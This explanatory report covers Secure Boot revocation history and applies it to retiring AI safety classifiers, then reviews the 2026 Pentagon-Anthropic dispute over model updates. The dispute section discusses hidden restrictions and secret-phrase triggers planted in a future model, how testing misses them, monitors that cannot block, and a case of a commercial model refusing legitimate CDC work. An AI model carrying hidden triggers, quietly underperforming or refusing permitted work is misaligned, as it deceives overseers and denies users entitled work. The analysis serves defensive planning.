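When a PC starts, its firmware loads a bootloader, a small program that then loads the operating system. Malware that gets in at this stage has control before Windows is running. *Forgotten UEFI shims undermining Secure Boot*, by the security company ESET, explains that the firmware checks each bootloader against two lists. The first, db, contains the certificates and file hashes that the PC trusts, and the second, dbx, contains those that are forbidden. A bootloader runs only if db covers it and dbx doesn't.

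Most manufacturers put the same Microsoft certificates in db, so a bootloader that Microsoft has signed will start on nearly any PC. When Microsoft fixes a flaw in a bootloader, it signs a new file, but the signature on the old file remains valid. A patched PC normally runs the new version but would still accept the old one, so an attacker can copy the old file onto it to carry out a downgrade attack.

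BlackLotus, malware that loads before Windows, worked this way. Criminals had been selling it for $5,000 since at least October 2022, according to ESET's findings quoted in Schneier on Security's *BlackLotus Malware Hijacks Windows Secure Boot Process* (2023). It brought its own vulnerable, validly signed files and could infect fully updated Windows 11 machines. The seller advertised that Microsoft couldn't block these files because the flaw affected hundreds of bootloaders still in use. ESET judged this claim to be true in *BlackLotus UEFI bootkit* (2023). The files were still missing from dbx 14 months after Microsoft patched the flaw.

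### Five years of revocation

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| January 2022 | Microsoft fixes the flaw |
| October 2022 or earlier | BlackLotus goes on sale |
| 1 March 2023 | ESET publishes its analysis |
| 9 May 2023 | Microsoft releases a further fix, off by default, and two revocation files that customers can apply by hand |
| 11 July 2023 | Microsoft simplifies the manual steps |
| 9 April 2024 | Microsoft offers a way to reject every Windows bootloader signed under its 2011 certificate |
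| 9 July 2024 | Microsoft adds a minimum version for its bootloader |
| 24 and 27 June 2026 | Two other Microsoft certificates from 2011 expire |
| 19 October 2026 | The 2011 certificate for Windows bootloaders expires |
| End of 2026 | Revocation of that certificate is still optional |

The May 2023 fix had no effect until customers updated their startup media, applied the revocations and enabled the fix, according to Microsoft's *Guidance related to Secure Boot Manager changes associated with CVE-2023-24932* (2023). Microsoft was cautious partly because a mistake would be hard to undo. The revocations are stored in the firmware, so they remain even if the owner erases the disk.

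Microsoft first tried to list the vulnerable bootloaders one by one. In 2024 it decided that distrusting the certificate they were all signed under was more reliable, according to its *How to manage the Windows Boot Manager revocations for Secure Boot changes* (2023). Distrusting that certificate also blocks bootloaders with no known flaw, so each PC first needs a new certificate from 2023 and a bootloader signed under it.

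In the final phase, Windows updates will revoke the 2011 certificate automatically, with no way to opt out. As of late August 2026, Microsoft hadn't set a date for this phase. It has promised at least six months' notice, so enforcement shouldn't begin before late February 2027.

ESET points out that Secure Boot ignores a certificate's expiry date, so the 2026 expiry of the 2011 certificates doesn't revoke the software signed under them. That software will still start unless dbx blocks it. A PC that never received the 2023 certificates also continues to start and to install most updates. However, it can't get new fixes for its startup software or new revocations, according to Microsoft's *When Secure Boot certificates expire on Windows devices* (2026). Digital Matters' *The 2011 Secure Boot Certificates Have Expired* (2026) adds that future major Windows releases won't install on such a PC.

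If a classifier developer changed its signing key, old builds would keep working after the old certificate expired, unless the verifier checked the date. A site that hadn't accepted the new key would appear healthy but couldn't install any more fixes.

### Forbidden hashes and minimum numbers

The dbx list has to fit in the PC's firmware storage, which typically has room for 32 kB of revocations. In 2020 researchers disclosed BootHole, a flaw in GRUB, the bootloader that most Linux systems use. Blocking the affected files took 150 hashes and three certificates, which filled 10 kB. Earlier entries brought the list to almost 15 kB, leaving room for only one more revocation as large as BootHole's. Linington's *Microsoft documents Windows 11 27H2 with PQC UEFI Secure Boot* reports that Microsoft's planned quantum-resistant version of Secure Boot calls for 256 kB of firmware storage. That does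 little to help older PCs.

The response was Secure Boot Advanced Targeting (SBAT), which revokes versions instead of individual files. It works through shim, a small bootloader that Microsoft signs for each Linux distributor. Shim contains the distributor's own certificate, so the distributor can update GRUB without asking Microsoft to sign each new version. According to shim's *SBAT.md*, each program carries its component's name and a generation number that goes up with security fixes. The PC stores a minimum generation number for each component, and shim refuses to load anything below it. Shim also checks its own number and stops if it is too low.

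Suppose 30 distributors have each signed five vulnerable versions of GRUB. Blocking them individually takes 150 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 4,800 bytes. With SBAT, the repaired versions all carry generation number 4, and the PC stores one seven-byte line, `grub,4`. That line blocks all 150 files, along with any forgotten builds numbered 3 or lower. If researchers then find a flaw in the repaired versions, blocking them by hash takes at least 30 more entries, whereas SBAT only requires changing the 4 to a 5.

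One distributor can also make a mistake that doesn't affect the others, so SBAT allows a separate number for each product. In the specification's example, a fictional Vendor C introduces a new flaw while adding the same fix as everyone else.

| Event | Minimums stored on the PC | What they block |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first flaw | `grub,3` | GRUB builds below generation 3 |
| Every distributor fixes a shared flaw | `grub,4` | All builds below generation 4 |
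| Vendor C corrects its own mistake | `grub,4` and `grub.vendorc,2` | Also Vendor C's faulty generation 4 build |
| Every distributor fixes a second shared flaw | `grub,5` | All builds below generation 5, including Vendor C's faulty one |

The extra line disappears in the last row because the new general minimum already covers it. A classifier developer could likewise retire a faulty laboratory edition without making every other site update.

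These numbers can't stop software written before SBAT existed. In February 2026 ESET reported 11 old shims that Microsoft had signed and never revoked. Shim has supported SBAT only since version 15.3, and these were version 0.9 or earlier, so they didn't check the minimums. One came with software for Finland's school-leaving exams. An attacker could copy any of the 11 to a PC that had never used the product it came with. Microsoft added their hashes to dbx on 9 June 2026, 113 days after ESET's report.

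Microsoft's own minimum-version check has a similar limit, because the Windows bootloader checks its own version number and older bootloaders don't contain the check. Revoking the 2011 certificate blocks those older bootloaders. For classifiers, the verifier or a measured loader should check the version, because if each classifier checked itself, an operator could choose a build from before the developer added the check.

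### The update that stopped Linux from starting

On 13 August 2024, a Windows update changed the SBAT minimums to block old Linux bootloaders. The flaw behind the change was already two years old, according to It's FOSS's *Oh, no! Windows Security Update Breaks Dual-Boot Linux Systems*. Microsoft meant to skip PCs with both Windows and Linux installed, but its detection missed some customised setups. On those machines, Linux could fail to start, with an error message that included "Something has gone seriously wrong".

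The problem affected Windows 10 22H2 through the latest Windows 11, and Windows Server 2012 and later, according to Thurrott's *Microsoft’s August Security Updates May Prevent Linux to Boot on Dual-Boot Devices*. Some Linux installation drives also stopped working. Microsoft had warned about this in the update's notes and advised users to get a newer copy from their Linux distributor.

The September 2024 update no longer contained the setting. This repair for dual-boot users also removed an automatic protection from Windows-only PCs, though their owners could still turn it on by hand. Microsoft released better Linux detection on 13 May 2025, nine months after the original update, and said this resolved the problem. According to Linuxiac's *Microsoft Fixes Windows Update That Broke GRUB in Dual-Boot Systems*, users who still couldn't start Linux could turn off Secure Boot temporarily or delete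 the SBAT policy. Either workaround weakened protection against old bootloaders.

Microsoft had used a Windows update to change a rule that governed other publishers' software. An AI site could make the same mistake if several models shared a verifier. Raising the minimum classifier version for one model might prevent another from restarting if its team hadn't installed the new build.

### Planning to retire a classifier

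Before a site withdraws build 42, someone should list everything that depends on it, including test systems and standby servers. Key-release logs are a good place to start but may omit a backup machine that hasn't started for a year. Microsoft tells organisations to try its revocations on one device of each type first. Its list of known problems includes some HP computers that needed new firmware, certain VMware virtual machines that failed to start afterwards, and Symantec's disk-encryption software, which was incompatible.

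After the 2011 certificate is revoked, a PC can't start from an old recovery drive, and these drives are easy to forget. Network boot, in which PCs load their startup software from a shared server, is even harder to handle because, Microsoft warns, the server can't switch to the new bootloader until every PC it serves trusts the new certificate. In March 2026, a Microsoft employee gave recovery drives and network boot as the reasons the company doesn't apply the revocation automatically (Microsoft, 2026).

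A classifier developer that changes its signing key should follow a similar order. Each server first has to trust the new key, then install the new build. The operator can then replace the recovery images and test one by restoring a server from it. The verifier should reject the old key only after that test. Microsoft's software prevents customers from taking its steps out of order, and a verifier could do the same.

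Microsoft has revised its enforcement schedule more than once, and without a fixed date, an organisation with other urgent projects has little reason to prepare. But a fixed date would have left some PCs unable to start if their manufacturers hadn't repaired the firmware. For a classifier, the contract could set a standard retirement date, such as 30 days after the developer releases the next build, and let the operator request a short extension for a named problem.

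Emergency revocation needs its own procedure, with a much shorter deadline based on the jailbreak's severity. The parties should decide beforehand who can order it and how much downtime they will accept. If routine retirement works well, fewer old builds will still be approved when an emergency comes, and fewer machines will depend on them.

When support for a product ends, the SBAT specification recommends raising the product's minimum above its last release, which disables every version. It gives the same advice for abandoned beta releases signed with a production key. Similarly, a developer that has signed an experimental classifier with a very loose threshold should make sure no site still accepts it.

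### What a verifier can do that a PC can't

Withdrawing a classifier should be much easier than revoking a bootloader. At a connected site, the key service can stop accepting build 42 with one change to its policy. It doesn't have to write to each server's firmware, and it has plenty of storage. The change also covers machines that are switched off, but it doesn't affect servers that already hold a key until they restart or their lease expires. If the change causes an outage, the key-release authority can approve build 42 again within minutes.

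A verifier that accepts only exact matches doesn't need a list of forbidden builds, but a policy that accepts anything the developer has signed is closer to Secure Boot and does need one.

There is also less time to revoke an outdated classifier than vulnerable boot software. An attacker needs administrator rights or physical access to the PC to use BlackLotus, which makes Microsoft's slow schedule easier to defend. A jailbreak may require only an account with access to the model. If somebody publishes a universal jailbreak for weapons questions, it would be hard to justify leaving the classifier update optional for even a few weeks.

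A disconnected site shares some of the PC's difficulties because the developer can't correct a mistake there remotely. Staff who bring in a policy that rejects build 42 should therefore bring build 43 and a new recovery image on the same visit.

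## The Pentagon dispute over who controls updates on classified networks

On the Pentagon's classified networks, Anthropic can't install an update, read a conversation or switch its model off. The Pentagon nevertheless declared the company a supply-chain risk in March 2026. The Pentagon's lawyers later said they were mainly worried about what Anthropic might put in the next version. Two courts have ruled on the designation, with opposite results.

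The dispute concerned whole models, and the version the Pentagon used had no classifier that could block a request, so applying the dispute to classifier updates is an extrapolation. It is still the clearest public example of a government and a developer arguing over who controls a delivered model.

### From a contract to a security designation

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, has used Claude Gov since March 2025. Anthropic built the Claude Gov models for national security agencies and supplied them through partner companies' platforms. U.S. District Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California set out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and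 lethal autonomous warfare.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that existing law didn't account for what AI could do with data about Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until 27 February 2026 to agree. That day, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth ordered the designation.

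Hegseth used two laws that let the Pentagon exclude suppliers who might sabotage its systems. Anthropic filed two cases because challenges under one law go to an ordinary federal court and challenges under the other go to the D.C. Circuit, an appeals court in Washington.

### What Anthropic could still control

Anthropic told the D.C. Circuit in its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026) that once Claude was running in a classified environment, the company could not access the model, see how anyone used it, disable it or change it. Anthropic also couldn't operate or access any "classifiers, probes, or other runtime monitoring systems". It had no technical way to enforce the usage restrictions, which existed only in the contract.

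The commercial version of Claude has safeguards that detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes intervene. Claude Gov's more limited monitor records a risk score for each prompt but can't block anything or affect the model's behaviour, and Anthropic can't see the scores. If somebody found a jailbreak that the monitor rated as harmless, Anthropic couldn't detect it from its own systems. The Pentagon might notice, but it isn't public whether anyone there reviews the scores.

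Judge Lin treated Anthropic's description of its access as undisputed, because the government offered no evidence against it.

Government lawyers did point to one case in which Claude had obstructed official work. In 2025 the ordinary commercial version, whose restrictions were designed for the general public, refused some prompts that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) submitted for legitimate work. It is unclear whether a classifier or the model itself refused them. Anthropic worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggested that the CDC considered the limits malicious or was unhappy with the outcome.

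### How a new version reached the network

To update a deployed Claude model, Anthropic had to train a new model, which then replaced the old one completely. It couldn't patch the model like ordinary software. The court papers describe most of the steps between training and replacement, but leave out many details.

| Step | Who did it | What isn't public |
|---|---|---|
| Train the new model | Anthropic | How often it made a new version for the Pentagon |
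| Deliver it | Anthropic, to the Pentagon or one of its main contractors | Who carried the files onto the classified network, and how |
| Test it | Cloud companies and the Pentagon | How long this took and what a model had to achieve to pass |
| Respond to problems | Anthropic, at the Pentagon's request | Whether the testers ever rejected a version |
| Approve it for operations | The Pentagon | Which office made the decision |

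The tests covered security and behaviour. Testers gave the model prompts that imitated real tasks, then compared its responses with model baselines and with human responses. Anthropic neither ran nor supervised these tests. Once deployed, the model stayed the same until the Pentagon approved a replacement.

It is also not public whether anyone used attestation. The cloud companies could have checked the model's files with ordinary hashes and signatures, without evidence from the hardware. Attestation could have given the Pentagon stronger proof that the model in service was the one it had tested, but not proof that the tested model was free of hidden behaviour.

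Little is known about the monitor either. It is unclear what kind of classifier produced the risk scores, or whether the Pentagon could install a new classifier without also installing a new version of Claude. If the two were always delivered together, even a small fix to the monitor would have had to wait for a whole new model to be tested and approved.

### What the government feared

The Pentagon's case began with a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the under secretary who was also negotiating with Anthropic. Michael wrote that the company could disable Claude or change its behaviour during military operations, and that the Pentagon would be operating "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

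Michael repeated this in a court declaration on 17 March. In the next declaration, a week later, Michael discussed only the risk from model updates. Government lawyers eventually wrote that Anthropic's real-time access to a deployed model was not the department's "true concern". They argued that Anthropic could secretly alter a future version in advance to reflect its own moral and policy judgments, and they called this model poisoning.

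The government damaged its credibility in California by changing its argument, but the later version is harder to rebut because it doesn't depend on a back door. Whoever trains the next model has a lot of influence over what it refuses. Anthropic had told the Pentagon that two military uses conflicted with its values, so officials had some reason to ask whether a future Claude would refuse those tasks or do them badly. Anthropic said that it could influence how its models behaved for the Pentagon, but only before deployment.

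Testing reduces this risk but can't remove it. Suppose a hidden restriction affects a share p of prompts and testers try n prompts chosen at random. The chance that none of their prompts triggers it is:

`chance of missing it = (1 − p)^n`

If the restriction affects one prompt in 10,000, testers who try 1,000 prompts will miss it about 90 percent of the time. Testers who know which topic to test need far fewer prompts. If the restriction affects one in 20 questions about autonomous drones, testers who ask 100 such questions will miss it less than 1 percent of the time. Both examples are illustrative and assume that testers recognise a deliberately poor answer. A restriction that activates only when a prompt contains a secret phrase would probably go undetected in any number of ordinary tests.

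The government can keep an approved version and refuse the next one, but this becomes less practical as AI improves. At the D.C. Circuit's hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas said it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the one the Pentagon would need three months later. By then, he said, AI would be "totally different from the AI of today" (Axios, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*, 2026).

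A buyer can depend less on a supplier by acquiring the right to change its product. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the Pentagon needs intellectual property rights from its contractors to modify and upgrade military AI, partly so that it can respond to new threats. With such rights, the Pentagon could in principle retrain a classifier itself, but it would also need the weights, suitable training data and skilled staff.

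Supporters of the designation also objected to a supplier having any say over lawful military operations. Thayer (2026) argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that the California decision gave too little weight to the uncertainty this creates for a military that relies on the product. Michael said Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that requesting an exception to a restriction would require calling the company in real time. Anthropic denied seeking any approval role in operations, and Judge Lin found no evidence that it had asked for more than its usage policy.

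### Why the two courts disagreed

Judge Lin ruled for Anthropic on 27 August. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, so its only remaining argument was its distrust of the company. Lin noted that many technology suppliers could try to hide unwanted functions in an update. In her view, the law covered covert sabotage by an adversary, but Anthropic had only asked questions and argued publicly over contract terms.

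Lin also found that the Pentagon tested each version extensively and that the government had offered no evidence that these tests would miss a vulnerability. Because the Pentagon decided when to deploy future models, possible faults in those models were not an emergency that could excuse designating the company without warning.

Other evidence suggested that officials didn't fear sabotage. Hegseth had threatened to use a different law to compel Anthropic to supply Claude, and the day after the designation, Michael told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal. Lin concluded that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it due process. The court entered final judgment and cancelled the designation under the law it was reviewing, according to Lee, Ramsden and Baptista (2026).

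The D.C. Circuit was more receptive to the government. In April it declined to suspend the other designation while it considered the case, though it acknowledged that Anthropic's petition raised "novel and difficult questions". The law firm Jones Walker reports that the court asked both sides whether Anthropic could affect its models before or after the models or their updates reached the Pentagon. Anthropic's lack of remote access addresses only what happens after delivery, since the company could still shape a model beforehand.

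At the May hearing, Katsas and Judge Neomi Rao questioned whether the court could second-guess Hegseth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

On 25 September the court upheld the designation 2–1. Katsas wrote the opinion, Rao joined it and Henderson dissented, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The majority held that balancing the risks of new technology was part of the Secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Press Rundown reports that the majority also found the Pentagon had enough grounds to conclude that keeping Claude in its systems posed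 a national security risk covered by the law.

The courts applied different laws. Both cover sabotage, but the one before the D.C. Circuit also covers attempts to "extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a system. The judges also differed over how much proof to require. Lin looked for a concrete reason to think Anthropic would tamper with a model and found none, while the D.C. Circuit majority left more of that judgment to the Secretary.

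Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the Pentagon's terms and kept quiet. This is a good answer to an accusation of secret hostility, but a weaker one to the worry that a company might openly hold a principle and train its next model to follow it. That worry, however, applies to every developer with its own principles, and the government offered little reason to treat Anthropic as an adversary when it could have changed suppliers under ordinary contract rules.

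Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November. The designation that the D.C. Circuit upheld still keeps Anthropic's products out of Pentagon contracts, including work by other contractors. Neither court decided who should control safeguard updates on a classified network.

### Deliveries to a disconnected site

Google sells a product for customers with similar needs, Google Distributed Cloud, which can run Gemini in a customer's own data centre without any outside connection. Google makes both the platform and the model, so it can test new versions of the two together. At the Pentagon, Anthropic made the model and other companies provided the cloud.

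At a disconnected site, someone has to obtain each new release elsewhere, check it and carry it in. The operator's maintenance schedule can therefore matter as much as the developer's release schedule. If a site accepts deliveries every 90 days, a classifier fix that just misses one waits almost three months, and the average wait is 45 days. Weekly deliveries would cut the average to three and a half days, but staff would have to scan and approve about 52 packages a year instead of four.

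An operator could keep the quarterly schedule for large releases and allow urgent classifier fixes in between. A classifier is usually much smaller than the model it protects, so carrying and scanning it takes less time. This arrangement works only if the developer ships the classifier separately from the model and the site has agreed beforehand on a quicker test for it.

### When stored approvals go out of date

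A disconnected site's local verifier can check evidence only against data already at the site. For a machine with NVIDIA GPUs, this data includes approved measurements of the GPU's firmware and driver, and a record of which certificates NVIDIA has revoked. NVIDIA's Trust Outpost keeps a local copy of data that a connected verifier would request over the internet. To check the classifier, the verifier would also need a local copy of the developer's list of approved classifier builds.

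| Information missing from the local copy | Likely result |
|---|---|
| Measurements for a new GPU driver | The verifier rejects a correctly updated machine |
| The revocation of a GPU's certificate | The verifier may accept evidence from a compromised GPU |
| Approval of a new classifier | The verifier rejects the repaired filter |
| Withdrawal of an old classifier's approval | The verifier accepts a filter with a known jailbreak |

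A site could run for months before anybody realised that revocations were missing, because their absence has no visible effect. Staff soon notice missing approvals because a machine can't start without them.

An expiry date on the data a site uses to verify builds limits how long the site can keep accepting a build after the developer withdraws approval. Suppose a courier brings in data on 1 June that is valid for 45 days, and the developer withdraws approval from build 42 on 3 June. The site's verifier keeps accepting build 42 until the next delivery on 1 July, 28 days later. If the operator cancels that delivery, the data expires on 16 July, and from then on the verifier rejects every build, including approved ones. Servers that already have the model's key keep running unless a lease stops them.

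A connected verifier can use a nonce to confirm that a reply about a certificate's status is new. A local verifier working from stored replies has to rely on their dates and its own clock.

The two kinds of data also come from different companies, so an operator could update NVIDIA's information but leave out the developer's withdrawals. The hardware would then pass every check, and the old classifier would stay approved. The developer could prevent this by combining both in one signed, numbered bundle that the verifier accepts only as a whole. But the developer could then stop the site from starting any machine by withholding the next bundle, which is the kind of power Michael accused Anthropic of having.

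### Forcing an update or refusing it

A developer has a serious argument for being able to force a safeguard update. It learns about attacks from all its customers, whereas one site sees only its own traffic. If the site ignores a warning about a weapons jailbreak, the victims may be people who had no part in that decision. The government may also be the party the safeguard is meant to restrain. An agency that wanted to use a model for illegal surveillance would have a reason to refuse a filter that detected it.

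Governments can make the equally serious reply that courts and voters hold them to account for how they use a model, but have much less control over a company's private decisions about what its model will refuse. A developer that can force one update can force others, and an update described as a jailbreak fix might also block legitimate military planning. An unexpected refusal during an operation could lead to deaths. Foreign governments may also worry that the US government could order the developer to act against them, as happened to foreign users in the Fable 5 recall.

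The government's case for controlling updates depends largely on who can reach the model. On a classified network, only authorised staff can type a jailbreak, although an outsider might hide instructions in a document that an analyst gives to the model. Relatively few people can exploit a weakness, and a faulty update could do great harm, so the government has a good case for testing every release and rejecting some. A government cloud that serves universities, contractors or the public has many more potential attackers. If its operator leaves a known weapons jailbreak unpatched for months, the danger extends far beyond its own staff.

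Giving up remote control also didn't earn Anthropic the Pentagon's trust. The company had no technical means of controlling the deployed model, or even of repairing the monitor, but officials still called Anthropic a risk because of what it might deliver next. However, if Anthropic had been able to force updates, Michael's original accusation would have been much more accurate.

A classifier that is separate from the main model is easier to trust than a new model because it can do less. If the operator cuts it off from the network and lets it return only a decision to allow or block, it can't rewrite an intelligence report or leak a prompt. A bad version can still block too much or too little. The operator can check for both by running the old and new versions on the same recorded prompts. If the two versions disagree on 60 of 10,000 prompts, staff need to read only those 60.

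This comparison would still miss a secret trigger, so the operator should keep a way to override a wrongful block. But the override also provides a way around the classifier. Requiring two officials to approve each override and keeping a record of it would make abuse harder, but it wouldn't stop a government whose officials had agreed to misuse the model.
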